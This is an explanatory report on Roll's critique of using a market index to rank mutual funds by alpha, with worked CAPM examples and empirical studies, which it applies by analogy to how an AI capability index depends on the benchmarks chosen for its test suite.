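# Can a different test suite reverse a ranking of AI models? Roll's critique of market indices applied to AI capability indices

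## How are investment funds and AI models each given a single score?

Investors comparing fund managers and people comparing AI models usually want a single score for each manager or model. A manager's score normally comes from comparing the fund with a stock index that stands in for "the market", and a model's score comes from a collection of tests. Somebody has to choose the index or the tests, and if another reasonable choice would put a different manager or model on top, the ranking depends partly on that choice.

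The economist Richard Roll raised this worry about funds in the 1970s. Roll (1978), in *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, imagined a contest in which each player picks a portfolio from a fixed list of assets and restores it to its original proportions after every period. The judges declare winners and losers after several periods, and after several rounds they call the consistent winners superior managers. The usual way to tell winners from losers requires a market index. Roll (1979), in *A reply to Mayers and Rice (1979)*, wrote that the basic problem was "being obliged to choose a market index". Several organisations now publish capability indices for AI models, and they have to choose a test suite in the same way.

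### Excess return, risk and beta

A fund's annual return is its gain over the year, including dividends, as a percentage of its value at the start. Anyone can earn some return at almost no risk by lending to a solvent government, so economists subtract a risk-free interest rate and call the remainder the excess return. For example, Doeswijk and Swinkels (2024), in *The Risk and Reward of Investing*, subtract the yield on Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt.

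Ranking funds by average excess return alone would reward risk-taking. Most investors dislike risk, so they hold risky assets only if those assets pay more on average. *The Capital Asset Pricing Model* (Fama and French, 2004) reports that US stocks earned an average excess return of 8.3 percent a year from 1927 to 2003, with a standard deviation (how far a typical year's return was from the average) of 21 percent. A manager with no insight who borrowed at the Treasury-bill rate to hold extra stocks would have earned a higher average return over those years than one who simply held the index.

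So a fair score has to allow for risk, and the question is which risk. A factory fire at one company barely matters to a portfolio of five hundred companies. A fall in the whole market does. Beta measures a fund's exposure to these market-wide swings:

beta = covariance of the fund's return with the market's return ÷ variance of the market's return

A fund with a beta of 1.2 tends to gain or lose 1.2 points when the market gains or loses one. The market has a beta of 1, because its covariance with itself is its variance.

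### The security market line and alpha

The capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which William Sharpe and John Lintner developed in the mid-1960s, links beta to reward:

expected excess return of a fund = beta × expected excess return of the market

The model assumes that investors care only about the average and variance of their returns, agree about the prospects of every asset, and can all borrow and lend at the same safe rate. Such investors all want the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much they borrow or lend. Since somebody must own every asset, this shared mix has to be the market portfolio, which holds every risky asset in proportion to its total market value. Under these assumptions the market portfolio is mean-variance efficient, meaning that no other portfolio has the same average return with less variance, or the same variance with a higher average return. The equation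 follows from this efficiency. If an asset's average return were higher than its beta warranted, investors could improve on the market portfolio by holding a little more of that asset, so the market portfolio would not be efficient.

On a chart with beta along the bottom and expected return up the side, the equation is a straight line that starts at the risk-free rate and passes through the market portfolio at a beta of 1. Economists call it the security market line. A fund's alpha is its vertical distance from that line:

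alpha = average excess return of the fund − beta × average excess return of the market

Suppose the risk-free rate is 3 percent and the market returns 11 percent on average, so its excess return is 8 percent. Two funds then score as follows.

| | Fund X | Fund Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 12% | 10% |
| Average excess return | 9% | 7% |
| Beta | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Excess return predicted from beta | 9.6% | 5.6% |
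| Alpha | −0.6 points | +1.4 points |

Fund X earned more, but Fund Y ranks higher on alpha. An investor could have matched Fund X's beta by borrowing 20 cents at the risk-free rate for every dollar of savings and investing the savings and the loan in an index fund. That would have averaged 9.6 percent above the risk-free rate, more than Fund X earned.

Alpha is commonly read as the manager's skill, which makes sense only if the CAPM is at least roughly true. Fama and French think the evidence against the CAPM is strong enough to invalidate most of its uses. They sorted US stocks into ten groups by beta, using returns from 1928 to 2003. The lowest-beta group earned 11.1 percent a year, compared with the 8.3 percent the CAPM implied, and the highest-beta group earned 13.7 percent, compared with 16.8. A fund would therefore tend to show a positive alpha just by buying low-beta stocks.

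### Jensen's 115 funds

The practice of scoring managers by alpha goes back to a paper of 1968. Jensen, in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, collected between 10 and 20 years of annual returns for each of 115 mutual funds. He used the Standard and Poor's Composite 500 index (the S&P 500) as the market and the yield on a one-year government bond as the risk-free rate. For each fund he then fitted a straight line to the yearly figures:

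fund's excess return in year t = alpha + beta × market's excess return in year t + random error

The slope of the fitted line estimates beta and the intercept estimates alpha. The CAPM sets the intercept at zero, but Jensen estimated it because a manager who could forecast prices would consistently earn more than the fund's beta warranted.

Few funds seemed able to do so. The average alpha was −0.011, meaning the funds earned about 1.1 percent a year less than their betas implied; 76 funds had negative alphas and 39 had positive ones. Adding back management expenses raised the average to −0.004. The average beta was only 0.84, so comparing the funds' raw returns with the index's, without adjusting for risk, would have been unfair to the funds.

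Jensen listed all 115 funds in order of alpha. An aerospace and science fund from Group Securities was last, at −0.0805, and the utilities series of the Franklin Custodian Funds was first, at +0.0582. Forty-five funds have alphas within one percentage point of zero, where standard errors of about a point are common, so much of the order there is noise. Even near the top, Jensen counted only three funds with alphas significantly above zero at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce five or six.

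Jensen wanted an absolute measure of performance because earlier studies could rank one fund above another without showing whether either was any good. He proposed alpha, on which a fund that picked stocks at random and held them would be expected to score zero. Roll's objection concerns the dependence of that zero on the choice of index.

### The market portfolio, which nobody observes

Jensen used the S&P 500 as his market proxy, the index that stands in for the market portfolio when investors judge funds. He knew it was imperfect and called it a poorer estimate for the years before March 1957, when it covered only 90 companies.

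The true market portfolio includes far more than any stock index. Roll (1977), in *A Critique of the Asset Pricing Theory's Tests*, argued that a valid test of the CAPM must include every individual asset. Fama and French note that these assets can in principle include real estate, consumer durables such as cars, and human capital (the value of people's future earnings).

Doeswijk and Swinkels have assembled one of the broadest measured versions of the market portfolio, covering stocks, bonds, commodities, cryptocurrencies and the part of real estate that financial investors can buy. They value it at $150 trillion, against $32 trillion for the S&P 500. State Street's *The Changing Makeup of the Global Market Portfolio* gives a more recent estimate of roughly $222 trillion at the end of 2025. Both portfolios contain only what financial investors hold. Doeswijk and Swinkels leave out family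 businesses, durable goods, human capital and most housing. They cite a value of $217 trillion for all real estate in the developed world in 2015, about twice their estimate for the entire investable portfolio that year. Human capital is probably worth even more, since World Bank staff estimated that it made up 64 percent of the world's wealth in 2018.

Much of this wealth has no market price, so better record-keeping would not close the gap. Nobody can buy a share in a stranger's lifetime wages, and a family firm may go generations without being sold. Appraisers can value some of these assets, but Doeswijk and Swinkels avoid appraisals, which they say lag behind market prices and make returns look steadier than they are.

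Economists disagree about how much the omissions matter. Jagannathan and Wang, in *The CAPM Is Alive and Well*, argued that stocks alone are not a reasonable proxy. Once they counted human capital as wealth, the CAPM explained 28 percent of the differences in average return among 100 stock portfolios, where Fama and French had found a flat relation between return and beta. But Fama and French cite a 1982 study in which Robert Stambaugh added bonds, real estate and consumer durables to US stocks. His tests of the model came out much the same, because swings in stock prices dominated the wider portfolio. Both studies tested the model rather than rankings of funds, so individual funds could still change places.

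### Benchmarks, test suites and capability indices

"Benchmark" means a reference portfolio in finance and a test in AI. State Street, for example, suggests the global market portfolio as "a natural benchmark" for investors. From here on, this report uses "benchmark" only in the AI sense and "market proxy" for the finance sense.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. AA-Omniscience, for instance, uses 3,000 factual questions to produce two scores, one for how often a model answers correctly and one for how well it avoids guessing when it does not know. More often, the score is the share of tasks a model gets right on its first attempt. Like an alpha, a benchmark score has sampling error, and NIST, the US standards agency, has used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate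 better ways of estimating that error.

A test suite is a collection of benchmarks, and a capability index turns a model's scores on the suite into one number. The simplest aggregation rule, meaning the procedure that does the turning, is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is the model's score on one benchmark, each w is that benchmark's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

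A current example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks for version 5.0.1, in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category makes up 25 percent of the total. Within the categories, the weights are uneven and are not proportional to the number of tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 software tasks, has a weight of 15 percent, while AutomationBench-AA, with 657 office-workflow tasks, has 5 percent. The firm also runs fourteen other evaluations, including tests of medical and legal work, that do not count towards the index.

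The arithmetic is easy to follow for a single model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. Their plain average is 26.05, and the official index is 26.0. (Small gaps like this come from rounding, and from one rating that Artificial Analysis freezes when it adds a model.)

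The builders of an index must also choose a scale. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, rather than a percentage. The rating is based largely on head-to-head comparisons of models' work. To fit it into the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 0.5. Some indices do not use a fixed average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead places models on a general capability scale and fits a curve from that scale to the scores on each benchmark.

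### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose one test suite ranks four models A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The swap between A and B is a reversal. A rank correlation measures the overall agreement between two rankings, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when they are in opposite order.

Spearman's rho works from the differences in rank. With n items and a difference of d places for each item,

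rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In the example, A and B each move one place and the others keep their places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Kendall's tau instead compares the order of the models in each pair. Four models make six pairs. Five pairs have the same order in both suites and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Swapping two adjacent models has the same effect on both measures at the top of the list as at the bottom. If the second suite had swapped C and D and left A in the lead, rho would still be 0.8 and tau still 0.67. In a long list, one such swap barely changes either measure. Desai and colleagues use Spearman's rho to compare rankings of 53 models, and in a list of that length, swapping only the top two models leaves rho above 0.9999.

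## Why can a fund's rank depend on the market index?

A fund's alpha depends on its beta, and its beta depends on the market proxy. Changing the proxy therefore changes the fund's alpha, even though its returns stay the same. The ranking would stay the same if every fund's alpha rose or fell by the same amount, but the changes generally differ from fund to fund. Roll traced the problem to whether the proxy is mean-variance efficient. If it is, every fund has an alpha of zero before expenses. If it isn't, alphas differ from zero, and another inefficient proxy can rank the funds differently.

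### Two funds and four proxies

Suppose investors can buy only two risky assets. Stocks have an average excess return of 6 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Bonds have an average excess return of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent. Stock and bond returns are uncorrelated. Fund P always holds 80 percent stocks and 20 percent bonds, and Fund Q always holds 40 percent stocks and 60 percent bonds. Neither manager forecasts anything. P's average excess return is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 percent, and Q's is 3.6 percent.

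If the proxy is made entirely of stocks, each fund's beta equals its share of stocks, because bonds are uncorrelated with the proxy. P has a beta of 0.8, so its predicted excess return is 4.8 percent and its alpha is 0.4 points. Q has a beta of 0.4, a predicted excess return of 2.4 percent and an alpha of 1.2 points, so Q ranks first.

Now let the proxy hold 20 percent stocks and 80 percent bonds. In squared percentage points, stocks have a variance of 400 and bonds a variance of 100, so

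variance of the proxy = 0.2² × 400 + 0.8² × 100 = 80

covariance of P with the proxy = 0.8 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 80

covariance of Q with the proxy = 0.4 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 80

Both funds have a beta of 1. The proxy earns 2.8 percent, so P's alpha is 2.4 points and Q's is 0.8, and P ranks first. The betas are equal because this proxy is the least risky mix of the two assets, and Roll showed that every asset has a beta of 1 against the least risky portfolio. The adjustment for risk then subtracts the same amount from every fund's return, so the fund with the highest raw return ranks first.

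| Proxy (stocks/bonds) | Proxy's excess return | Beta of P | Beta of Q | Alpha of P | Alpha of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 6.0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| 60/40 | 4.4% | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 43/57 (exactly 3/7 and 4/7) | 3.7% | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 20/80 | 2.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

A fund's alpha is the weighted average of the alphas of its holdings. Against the all-stock proxy, stocks have an alpha of zero and bonds an alpha of 2 points, so Q, the fund with more bonds, ranks first. Against the 20/80 proxy, stocks have an alpha of 3.2 points and bonds an alpha of −0.8 points, so P, the fund with more stocks, ranks first. Q ranks first whenever stocks make up more than 3/7 of the proxy, and P ranks first whenever they make up less.

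Each fund has the higher alpha when the other is used as the market index. With P as the index, Q has an alpha of 0.8 points and P has zero. With Q as the index, P has an alpha of 0.16 points and Q has zero.

### Efficiency and the straight line

The 3/7 proxy gives both funds an alpha of zero because it is mean-variance efficient when investors can borrow and lend at the risk-free rate. An investor who borrowed to buy more of the proxy until the standard deviation reached 20 percent would average 7.2 percent above the risk-free rate. Stocks have the same standard deviation but average only 6 percent above that rate.

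To see why efficiency has this effect, suppose an investor who holds some portfolio borrows a little money and buys more of one asset. The portfolio's average excess return rises in proportion to the asset's own average excess return. Its variance rises in proportion to the asset's covariance with the portfolio. If one asset added more return per unit of added variance than another, the investor could buy the first, sell the second and end up with a better portfolio. No such trade exists when the portfolio is efficient, so for every asset

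average excess return of the asset ÷ its covariance with the portfolio = average excess return of the portfolio ÷ variance of the portfolio

Multiplying both sides by the covariance gives

average excess return of the asset = beta × average excess return of the portfolio

This is the security market line, with every asset exactly on it. Conversely, if every asset lies on the line, no small trade improves the portfolio, and no large trade does either, because variance is a convex function of the holdings. Average returns are therefore an exact linear function of betas if and only if the proxy is efficient. The all-stock portfolio is not efficient, because bonds have no covariance with it, so buying a few of them with borrowed money would add return and almost no variance.

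Roll proved a more general version that does not need a risk-free asset. He minimised a portfolio's variance for a chosen average return. In the solution, every asset's covariance with the portfolio equals a constant times the asset's average return, plus another constant. Many portfolios can then be efficient, and they form a curve called the efficient frontier. Each has its own straight line relating beta to average return, which starts at the average return of a "zero-beta" portfolio, one uncorrelated with the proxy. The same security might have a beta of 1.5 against one efficient portfolio and 0.5 against another.

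The proof requires only that at least two assets have different average returns and that no asset or mix of assets is riskless or an exact copy of another. It assumes nothing about how investors behave or how markets set prices. In any table of past returns that meets the two conditions, infinitely many portfolios give a perfect line.

A proxy's closeness to efficiency does not determine how closely average returns follow a straight line when plotted against beta. Kandel and Stambaugh (1994), in *Portfolio Inefficiency and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, took monthly returns from 1926 to 1992 on ten groups of New York shares, sorted by company size, and recombined the groups into ten new assets that offered investors the same opportunities. One proxy earned 0.88 percentage points a month less than the efficient portfolio with the same variance, yet the new assets lay almost perfectly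 on a line. For a second proxy and a different recombination, the inefficiency was too small to see on a chart, yet a straight-line fit on beta explained less than 0.01 percent of the differences in average return. Roll and Ross (1994), in *On the Cross-sectional Relation between Expected Returns and Betas*, showed that even without recombining, a proxy fairly close to the frontier can produce no relation between average returns and betas.

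Because funds are combinations of assets, a fund can have a large alpha even when the proxy is nearly efficient, but only if it takes extreme positions. Q is almost efficient, and with Q as the proxy, P's alpha is only 0.16 points. A fund that sold bonds short to hold five times its capital in stocks would have an alpha of 1.84 points.

### Zero alphas and the paradox they create

A fund's average return and beta are weighted averages of those of its holdings, so if every asset lies on the line, every fixed mix of those assets does too. Measured against an efficient proxy, every such fund therefore has an alpha of zero before expenses. After expenses, each fund falls below the line by the amount of its costs, so ranking the funds by alpha orders them from lowest cost to highest.

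Over any decade, some funds have non-zero alphas by luck, even against a proxy that investors had good reason to expect would be efficient. Statistical tests can allow for this luck. All funds' alphas are exactly zero only against the portfolio that turned out to be efficient over that decade, and nobody can identify that portfolio in advance.

A fund's alpha can differ reliably from zero only if the proxy is inefficient, and Roll asked what could justify judging funds by an inefficient proxy. Peasnell, Skerratt and Taylor (1979) described this as a paradox in *An Arbitrage Rationale for Tests of Mutual Fund Performance*. If the market portfolio is efficient, a fund can appear to earn more than its risk warrants only when investors compare it with an inefficient proxy. If the market portfolio is inefficient, the CAPM does not hold, so the comparison has no theoretical basis.

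They also derived a formula for the alpha that an inefficient proxy produces:

alpha = excess return of the proxy × (beta against an efficient portfolio − beta against the proxy)

The efficient portfolio here is the one with the same average return as the all-stock proxy, 6 percent above the risk-free rate. P's beta is 5.2/6, or about 0.87, against the efficient portfolio and 0.8 against stocks. Multiplying the difference by 6 gives P's alpha of 0.4 points. Q's betas are 0.6 against the efficient portfolio and 0.4 against stocks, so its alpha is 1.2 points. To predict even the sign of the difference between a fund's two betas, an investor would need to know both the efficient portfolio and the proxy in detail, and an investor who knew the efficient portfolio would not need the proxy.

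Sometimes the error follows a simple pattern. If the proxy lies on the frontier of risky assets but its zero-beta portfolio earns more than the risk-free rate, then

alpha = (zero-beta return − risk-free rate) × (1 − beta)

The all-stock proxy is such a case. Bonds are its zero-beta portfolio and earn 2 points above the risk-free rate, so P's alpha is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and Q's is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Funds with low betas rank high only because their betas are low. Jensen had found that alphas in his sample tended to fall as betas rose, which he attributed to sampling error. Peasnell and colleagues thought this formula offered a more worrying explanation.

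They did not recommend going back to raw returns, which would be as unfair to British unit trusts, the local equivalent of mutual funds, as to Jensen's low-beta funds. One study had estimated betas for more than 300 trusts, and none was above 1.

Peasnell and colleagues preferred to treat alpha as the profit from buying the fund and selling short an alternative investment of similar risk. Part of this interpretation holds whether or not the proxy is efficient. Q's alpha of 1.2 against stocks means that Q earned 1.2 points a year more than an investor with 40 percent in stocks and 60 percent in Treasury bills. This comparison of two strategies holds even though Q's manager has no skill, so it is not evidence of skill.

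### Choosing the alphas first

According to Ferguson's *Performance Measurement Doesn't Make Sense* (1980), Roll concluded that the right market proxy can produce virtually any set of alphas, so rankings by alpha are arbitrary. This is nearly right, and the formula for beta shows how to find such a proxy.

To find the proxy that gives each asset a chosen alpha, we subtract that alpha from the asset's average excess return. Beta must account for the remainder, so the proxy's covariances with the assets must be proportional to their remainders. When the assets are uncorrelated, dividing each remainder by the asset's variance gives the proxy's holdings, up to scale. For example, if the target alphas are −0.6 points for stocks and +0.9 for bonds, the remainders are 6.6 and 1.1. Dividing these by the variances, 400 and 100, gives 0.0165 and 0.011, a ratio of 3 to 2, which is the 60/40 proxy in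 the table.

The method's one constraint is that the alphas of the proxy's holdings, weighted by their shares, must add up to zero, because a proxy always has a beta of 1 and an alpha of zero against itself. Here, 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0. This limits the size of the alphas far more than their order, since the analyst can usually rescale the targets or add the same amount to all of them until they meet the constraint.

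Some targets require a proxy with negative holdings, which few people would accept as a stand-in for the market, where every holding is positive. "Virtually any" therefore overstates the freedom of an analyst choosing among reasonable indices. But P and Q swap ranks even among the four proxies in the table, which are all ordinary mixes of stocks and bonds with no negative holdings.

### Testing the model and ranking the managers

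The 1977 paper is mainly about testing the CAPM. Roll argued that the model has only one testable hypothesis, that the market portfolio is mean-variance efficient. The straight-line relation between expected return and beta follows from that by algebra, so finding a straight line with a proxy shows only that the proxy is efficient. He imagined a world of 1,000 assets in which a researcher has data on 500. Some well-diversified portfolio of the 500 will fit the line perfectly in the researcher's sample, even if the market portfolio of all 1,000 is inefficient. An inefficient proxy can also lead the researcher to reject the model when it is true.

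Only one of the paper's eleven numbered conclusions concerns Jensen's measure. Roll made the ranking of managers his main subject in 1978, with his imagined contest. Lehmann and Modest (1985), in *Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, summarised the two papers as arguing that it is logically inconsistent to measure abnormal performance with the CAPM, because the model's own assumptions rule out such performance.

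A complete inventory of the world's assets, with prices, would make the CAPM testable, but it would not settle how funds should be ranked. If the complete market portfolio were efficient, every fund's alpha would be zero, and if it were inefficient, the theory would give no reason to use it as the standard. The difficulty of observing human capital or housing therefore matters much more for testing the CAPM than for ranking funds.

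P and Q could be two entries in the contest, since both keep to fixed proportions. Over long intervals, judges using an all-stock proxy would consistently pick Q as the winner, while judges using the 20/80 proxy would consistently pick P. Such consistency is supposed to separate skill from luck, but neither contestant has any skill. A longer record reduces random error but doesn't resolve the disagreement between the judges, much as repeated runs of an AI benchmark reduce noise but don't determine which benchmarks belong in the suite.

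### Proxies that move together

Common stock indices tend to rise and fall together. Roll cited correlations between 0.906 and 0.985 among five widely used indices, for data from the mid-1920s to the mid-1960s. He warned that different market proxies can lead to quite different inferences, even though high correlation makes their exact composition seem unimportant.

Roll's main illustration came from an influential test of the CAPM by Fischer Black, Michael Jensen and Myron Scholes, who used monthly returns from 1931 to 1965. They rejected the Sharpe–Lintner version of the model, in which the line starts at the risk-free rate. That rate averaged 1.92 percent a year, but their line started at 5.98 percent, the average return on their zero-beta portfolio. Roll worked out which proxy would have made the line start at 1.92 percent. It had an average return of 12.34 percent a year, compared with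 18.96 percent for the proxy the three economists had used. Roll's proxy would have fitted the model perfectly, even though its correlation with theirs was 0.895.

The calculation assumes that the original proxy lay on the efficient frontier. Roll thought this was very unlikely to be exactly true, because the sample contained only shares, and he offered the numbers as examples. He also could not check whether the alternative portfolio held a positive amount of every share, as a credible market proxy should. A second set of returns, from 1962 to 1972, gave a correlation of 0.986 with an assumed risk-free rate of 3 percent.

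Both cases concern tests of the model, but the same thing can happen to rankings. In the two-fund example, a 60/40 proxy and a 40/60 proxy have a correlation of 0.95, yet the first ranks Q above P (alphas of +0.3 and −0.3 points) and the second ranks P above Q (+0.16 and zero). Two proxies just on either side of 3/7 can be almost perfectly correlated and still rank the funds in opposite orders, but the alphas are then close to zero, so few investors would notice the difference. A high correlation between proxies makes large disagreements less likely for ordinary funds, but it doesn't rule out a change in which fund ranks first.

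### A ranking without a proxy

The Sharpe ratio, named after the William Sharpe who helped develop the CAPM, avoids the choice of proxy altogether:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return of the fund ÷ standard deviation of the fund's return

P's standard deviation is 16.1 percent and Q's is 10 percent, so P's ratio is 5.2/16.1, or about 0.32, and Q's is 3.6/10, or 0.36. Q ranks first by this measure whichever index an analyst prefers. No mix of the two assets has a ratio above 0.361, the ratio of the efficient 3/7 portfolio.

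The Sharpe ratio still depends on a risk-free rate. If that rate were one percentage point higher and the funds' returns stayed the same, both ratios would be about 0.26, with P very slightly ahead. The ratio also treats the fund as the investor's only risky holding. A fund that invests in a single industry may have a poor Sharpe ratio because its returns vary widely, and still be a good addition to a portfolio that lacks that industry.

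Ferguson thought this was a reason to give up rankings entirely. A rational investor divides money among all the available funds according to how they combine, and a list from best to worst does not contain that information. If P and Q are the only funds available, the best mix of risky assets is one-fourteenth P and thirteen-fourteenths Q, which is slightly better than holding only Q, the higher-ranked fund.

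### Funds above and below the line

Alpha can also fail to separate good portfolios from bad ones. *The Analytics of Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line* (Dybvig and Ross, 1985) shows this for the case in which everyone has the same information and the proxy is inefficient. In general, efficient and inefficient portfolios can both lie above the line, and both can lie below it. If the line starts at the return on a riskless asset that investors can buy, efficient portfolios must lie above it, but portfolios that are inefficient to any degree can lie above it too.

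The stock and bond example, which has a riskless asset, shows the second result. Against the all-stock proxy, the efficient 3/7 portfolio has an alpha of 1.14 points. An all-bond fund has an alpha of 2 points, the highest of any mix without short selling, but its Sharpe ratio of 0.20 is the lowest of any such mix.

When there is a riskless asset, we can still infer that a fund with a negative true alpha is not efficient, whichever proxy we use. P's alpha of −0.3 against the 60/40 proxy is therefore enough to establish that P is not the best available mix. We cannot conclude from a positive alpha whether a fund is efficient.

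A positive alpha is useful to an investor whose only risky holding is the proxy. By the earlier argument about small trades, that investor would gain by adding a little of the fund. Bonds have a high alpha against stocks because an investor with only stocks would gain a lot from adding some bonds. An investor with 80 percent in bonds needs more stocks, and the alphas against the 20/80 proxy reflect that. The two rankings are therefore useful to different investors, but neither shows which manager is more talented. Grauer (1991), in *Further Ambiguity When Performance Is Measured by the Security Market Line*, argued that a fund's position relative to the line can be irrelevant even in an economy where investors care only about average return and variance.

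### Managers with private information

The argument so far assumes that the funds hold fixed mixes of assets and that managers know only what everyone else knows. David Mayers and Edward Rice objected in 1979 that real skill consists of knowing more than others. According to Lehmann and Modest, Mayers and Rice relaxed the CAPM's assumptions and found conditions under which alpha validly measures ability.

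Their case is intuitive because the algebra that forces every alpha to zero covers only fixed mixes of the assets, and a well-informed manager changes the mix as news arrives. For example, a manager might learn each year which of two similar companies will do better and buy its shares, while keeping the fund's exposure to the market the same as the proxy's. If this adds 2 points a year to the fund's return, the fund has a beta of 1 and an alpha of 2, even when the proxy is efficient for investors without that information.

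This conclusion holds for a manager who picks individual shares. Lehmann and Modest report that Dybvig and Ross showed in a 1981 paper that it fails for managers who can time the market, meaning they know when the whole market is likely to do well. Ordinary investors see only the fund's returns, so the manager's well-judged changes in exposure look to them like needless variance.

An example with exaggerated numbers shows how bad the error can be. In good years, the market's excess return is 40 or 20 percent with equal probability. In ordinary years, it is 20 or 0 percent, also with equal probability. The two kinds of year are equally common, and only the manager can tell them apart in advance. The manager holds the market in ordinary years and borrows to hold three times as much in good ones, so the fund earns 120, 60, 20 or 0 percent. Its average excess return is 50 percent and its beta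 is 3. The market averages 20 percent, so the security market line predicts 60 percent, and the fund's alpha is −10 percentage points. The manager has real information and uses it sensibly by raising exposure in good years, yet the fund scores worse than one run by someone with no information.

In a reply the same year, Roll said that Mayers and Rice had not resolved the ambiguity of having to choose an index. He also thought that they had misunderstood what makes the CAPM unusual to test and had ignored other theories of asset prices, and he noted that there were other ways of evaluating performance that were in some respects better. His main point holds even for the manager who picks the right company each year. That manager's alpha reliably equals the 2 points of skill only when the proxy is efficient for people without private information, and an analyst still has to decide which index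 that is. If the proxy is inefficient, the measured alpha also includes an error like the one that separates P from Q, and the fund's returns do not show how much of the total is skill and how much is error.

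## Do real mutual-fund rankings change with the index?

Roll proved that a change of index can reorder funds, but the evidence on how much it reorders real mutual funds is mixed. Two pairs of economists studied the same 130 funds over the same fifteen years. One pair concluded that the rankings were quite sensitive to the index, and the other that they were rather insensitive. Later authors nevertheless often treat the question as answered. For example, *Does the Composition of the Market Portfolio Matter for Performance Rankings* (Benefield, Anderson and Zumpano, 2007) summarises earlier research as showing that the choice of proxy significantly affects the rankings of mutual funds.

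### Two stock indices and 130 funds

Lehmann and Modest used monthly returns from January 1968 to December 1982. They analysed three five-year periods separately because they doubted that a fund's risk would stay constant for fifteen years. The funds took varied amounts of risk, but Lehmann and Modest excluded municipal-bond and option funds, and most of the funds in the sample had survived until mid-1980.

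They estimated alphas by Jensen's method against two standard indices of New York Stock Exchange shares. The value-weighted index held each company in proportion to its total market value, so the largest companies dominated it. The equal-weighted index held the same dollar amount of every company, so small companies counted for far more.

Lehmann and Modest converted rank correlations into places moved, which makes them easier to judge. Rearranging the formula for Spearman's rho gives

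typical shift in places = √((1 − rho) × (n² − 1) ÷ 6)

where "typical" means the square root of the average squared shift. Among 130 funds, a rho of 0.68 sounds like fair agreement, but it corresponds to a typical shift of 30 places. A random reshuffle would give about 53. The table compares the alphas from the two indices. Its last column uses the ordinary correlation, which depends on the sizes of the alphas and not just on their order.

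| Period | Rank correlation | Typical shift | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–72 | 0.55 | 35 places | 0.96 |
| 1973–77 | 0.18 | 48 places | 0.72 |
| 1978–82 | 0.67 | 31 places | 0.41 |

On these figures, an investor who switched indices in the middle period would have got a ranking almost unrelated to the first. The choice of index could also change whether the funds appeared to outperform on average. In 1978–82 the average alpha was about +1.4 percent a year against the value-weighted index and about −3.2 percent against the equal-weighted one.

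### Doubts about the rank correlations

The second and fourth columns of the table seem inconsistent. When two sets of scores jointly follow a bell curve, their rank correlation and ordinary correlation are almost equal. An ordinary correlation of 0.96 would then mean a typical shift of about 11 places rather than 35.

Lehmann and Modest attribute such gaps between the ordinary and rank correlations to outliers. A few funds with very large alphas on both indices can raise the ordinary correlation even when all the other funds change places. That is possible, but some of the gaps are extreme. In 1973–77 the funds' average excess returns, with no adjustment for risk, had an ordinary correlation of 0.89 with their alphas against the value-weighted index, but a rank correlation of −0.21. For outliers to explain that gap, a handful of funds would have to account for nearly all the variation.

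The 1985 working paper also contains at least one misprint. For 1973–77, it reports that the funds' alphas against the equal-weighted index had an average of −0.05 percent a month and a standard deviation of 0.41. It lists their average absolute value as 0.57, which is impossible if the other two figures are right. This doesn't show that the rank correlations are wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. When the *Journal of Finance* published the study in 1987, Lehmann and Modest still reported little similarity between rankings based on different standards of normal performance.

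Even if we treat the higher of the two correlations in each period as the rank correlation, the typical shifts would be 11, 28 and 31 places. The index would still have mattered a good deal in two of the three periods.

### The same funds over fifteen years

Glosten and Jagannathan (1994), in *A contingent claim approach to performance evaluation*, used Lehmann and Modest's data to test a different measure, designed to handle managers who time the market. A skilled timer can have a negative alpha.

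A manager who moves into shares before they rise and out before they fall earns returns that resemble those on a call option. Such an option pays the amount by which the index ends above a set level, and pays nothing if the index ends below it. Glosten and Jagannathan therefore added an option to Jensen's equation:

fund's excess return = a + b × index's excess return + c × payoff of a call option on the index + random error

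They then priced each part. An investor can get the index's excess return for nothing by borrowing to buy the index, so b adds no value. The constant a is worth its discounted amount, and the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, gives the option's value. The total estimates what the manager's service is worth per dollar invested. If c is zero, the total is a rescaled alpha.

They calculated this value for each fund over the whole fifteen years, once with a value-weighted index and once with an equal-weighted one.

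| | Value-weighted index | Equal-weighted index |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the manager's service | −0.1% a year | −3.1% a year |
| Funds with a positive value | 59 of 130 | 16 of 130 |
| Value of the highest-ranked fund | 10.1% a year | 7.6% a year |

The rank correlation between the two columns was 0.958 with one option and 0.971 with three, corresponding to typical shifts of 11 and 9 places. Templeton Growth ranked first every time.

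The choice of index strongly affected whether a fund appeared to be worth its investors' money but had little effect on its rank. Glosten and Jagannathan noticed that the equal-weighted index lowered the values by a roughly constant amount, which leaves the order almost unchanged. They suspected that most funds resembled the value-weighted index, which itself scored badly against the equal-weighted index. Most of the 43 funds that lost their positive value probably did so because they held large companies, and their holdings were the same under both indices.

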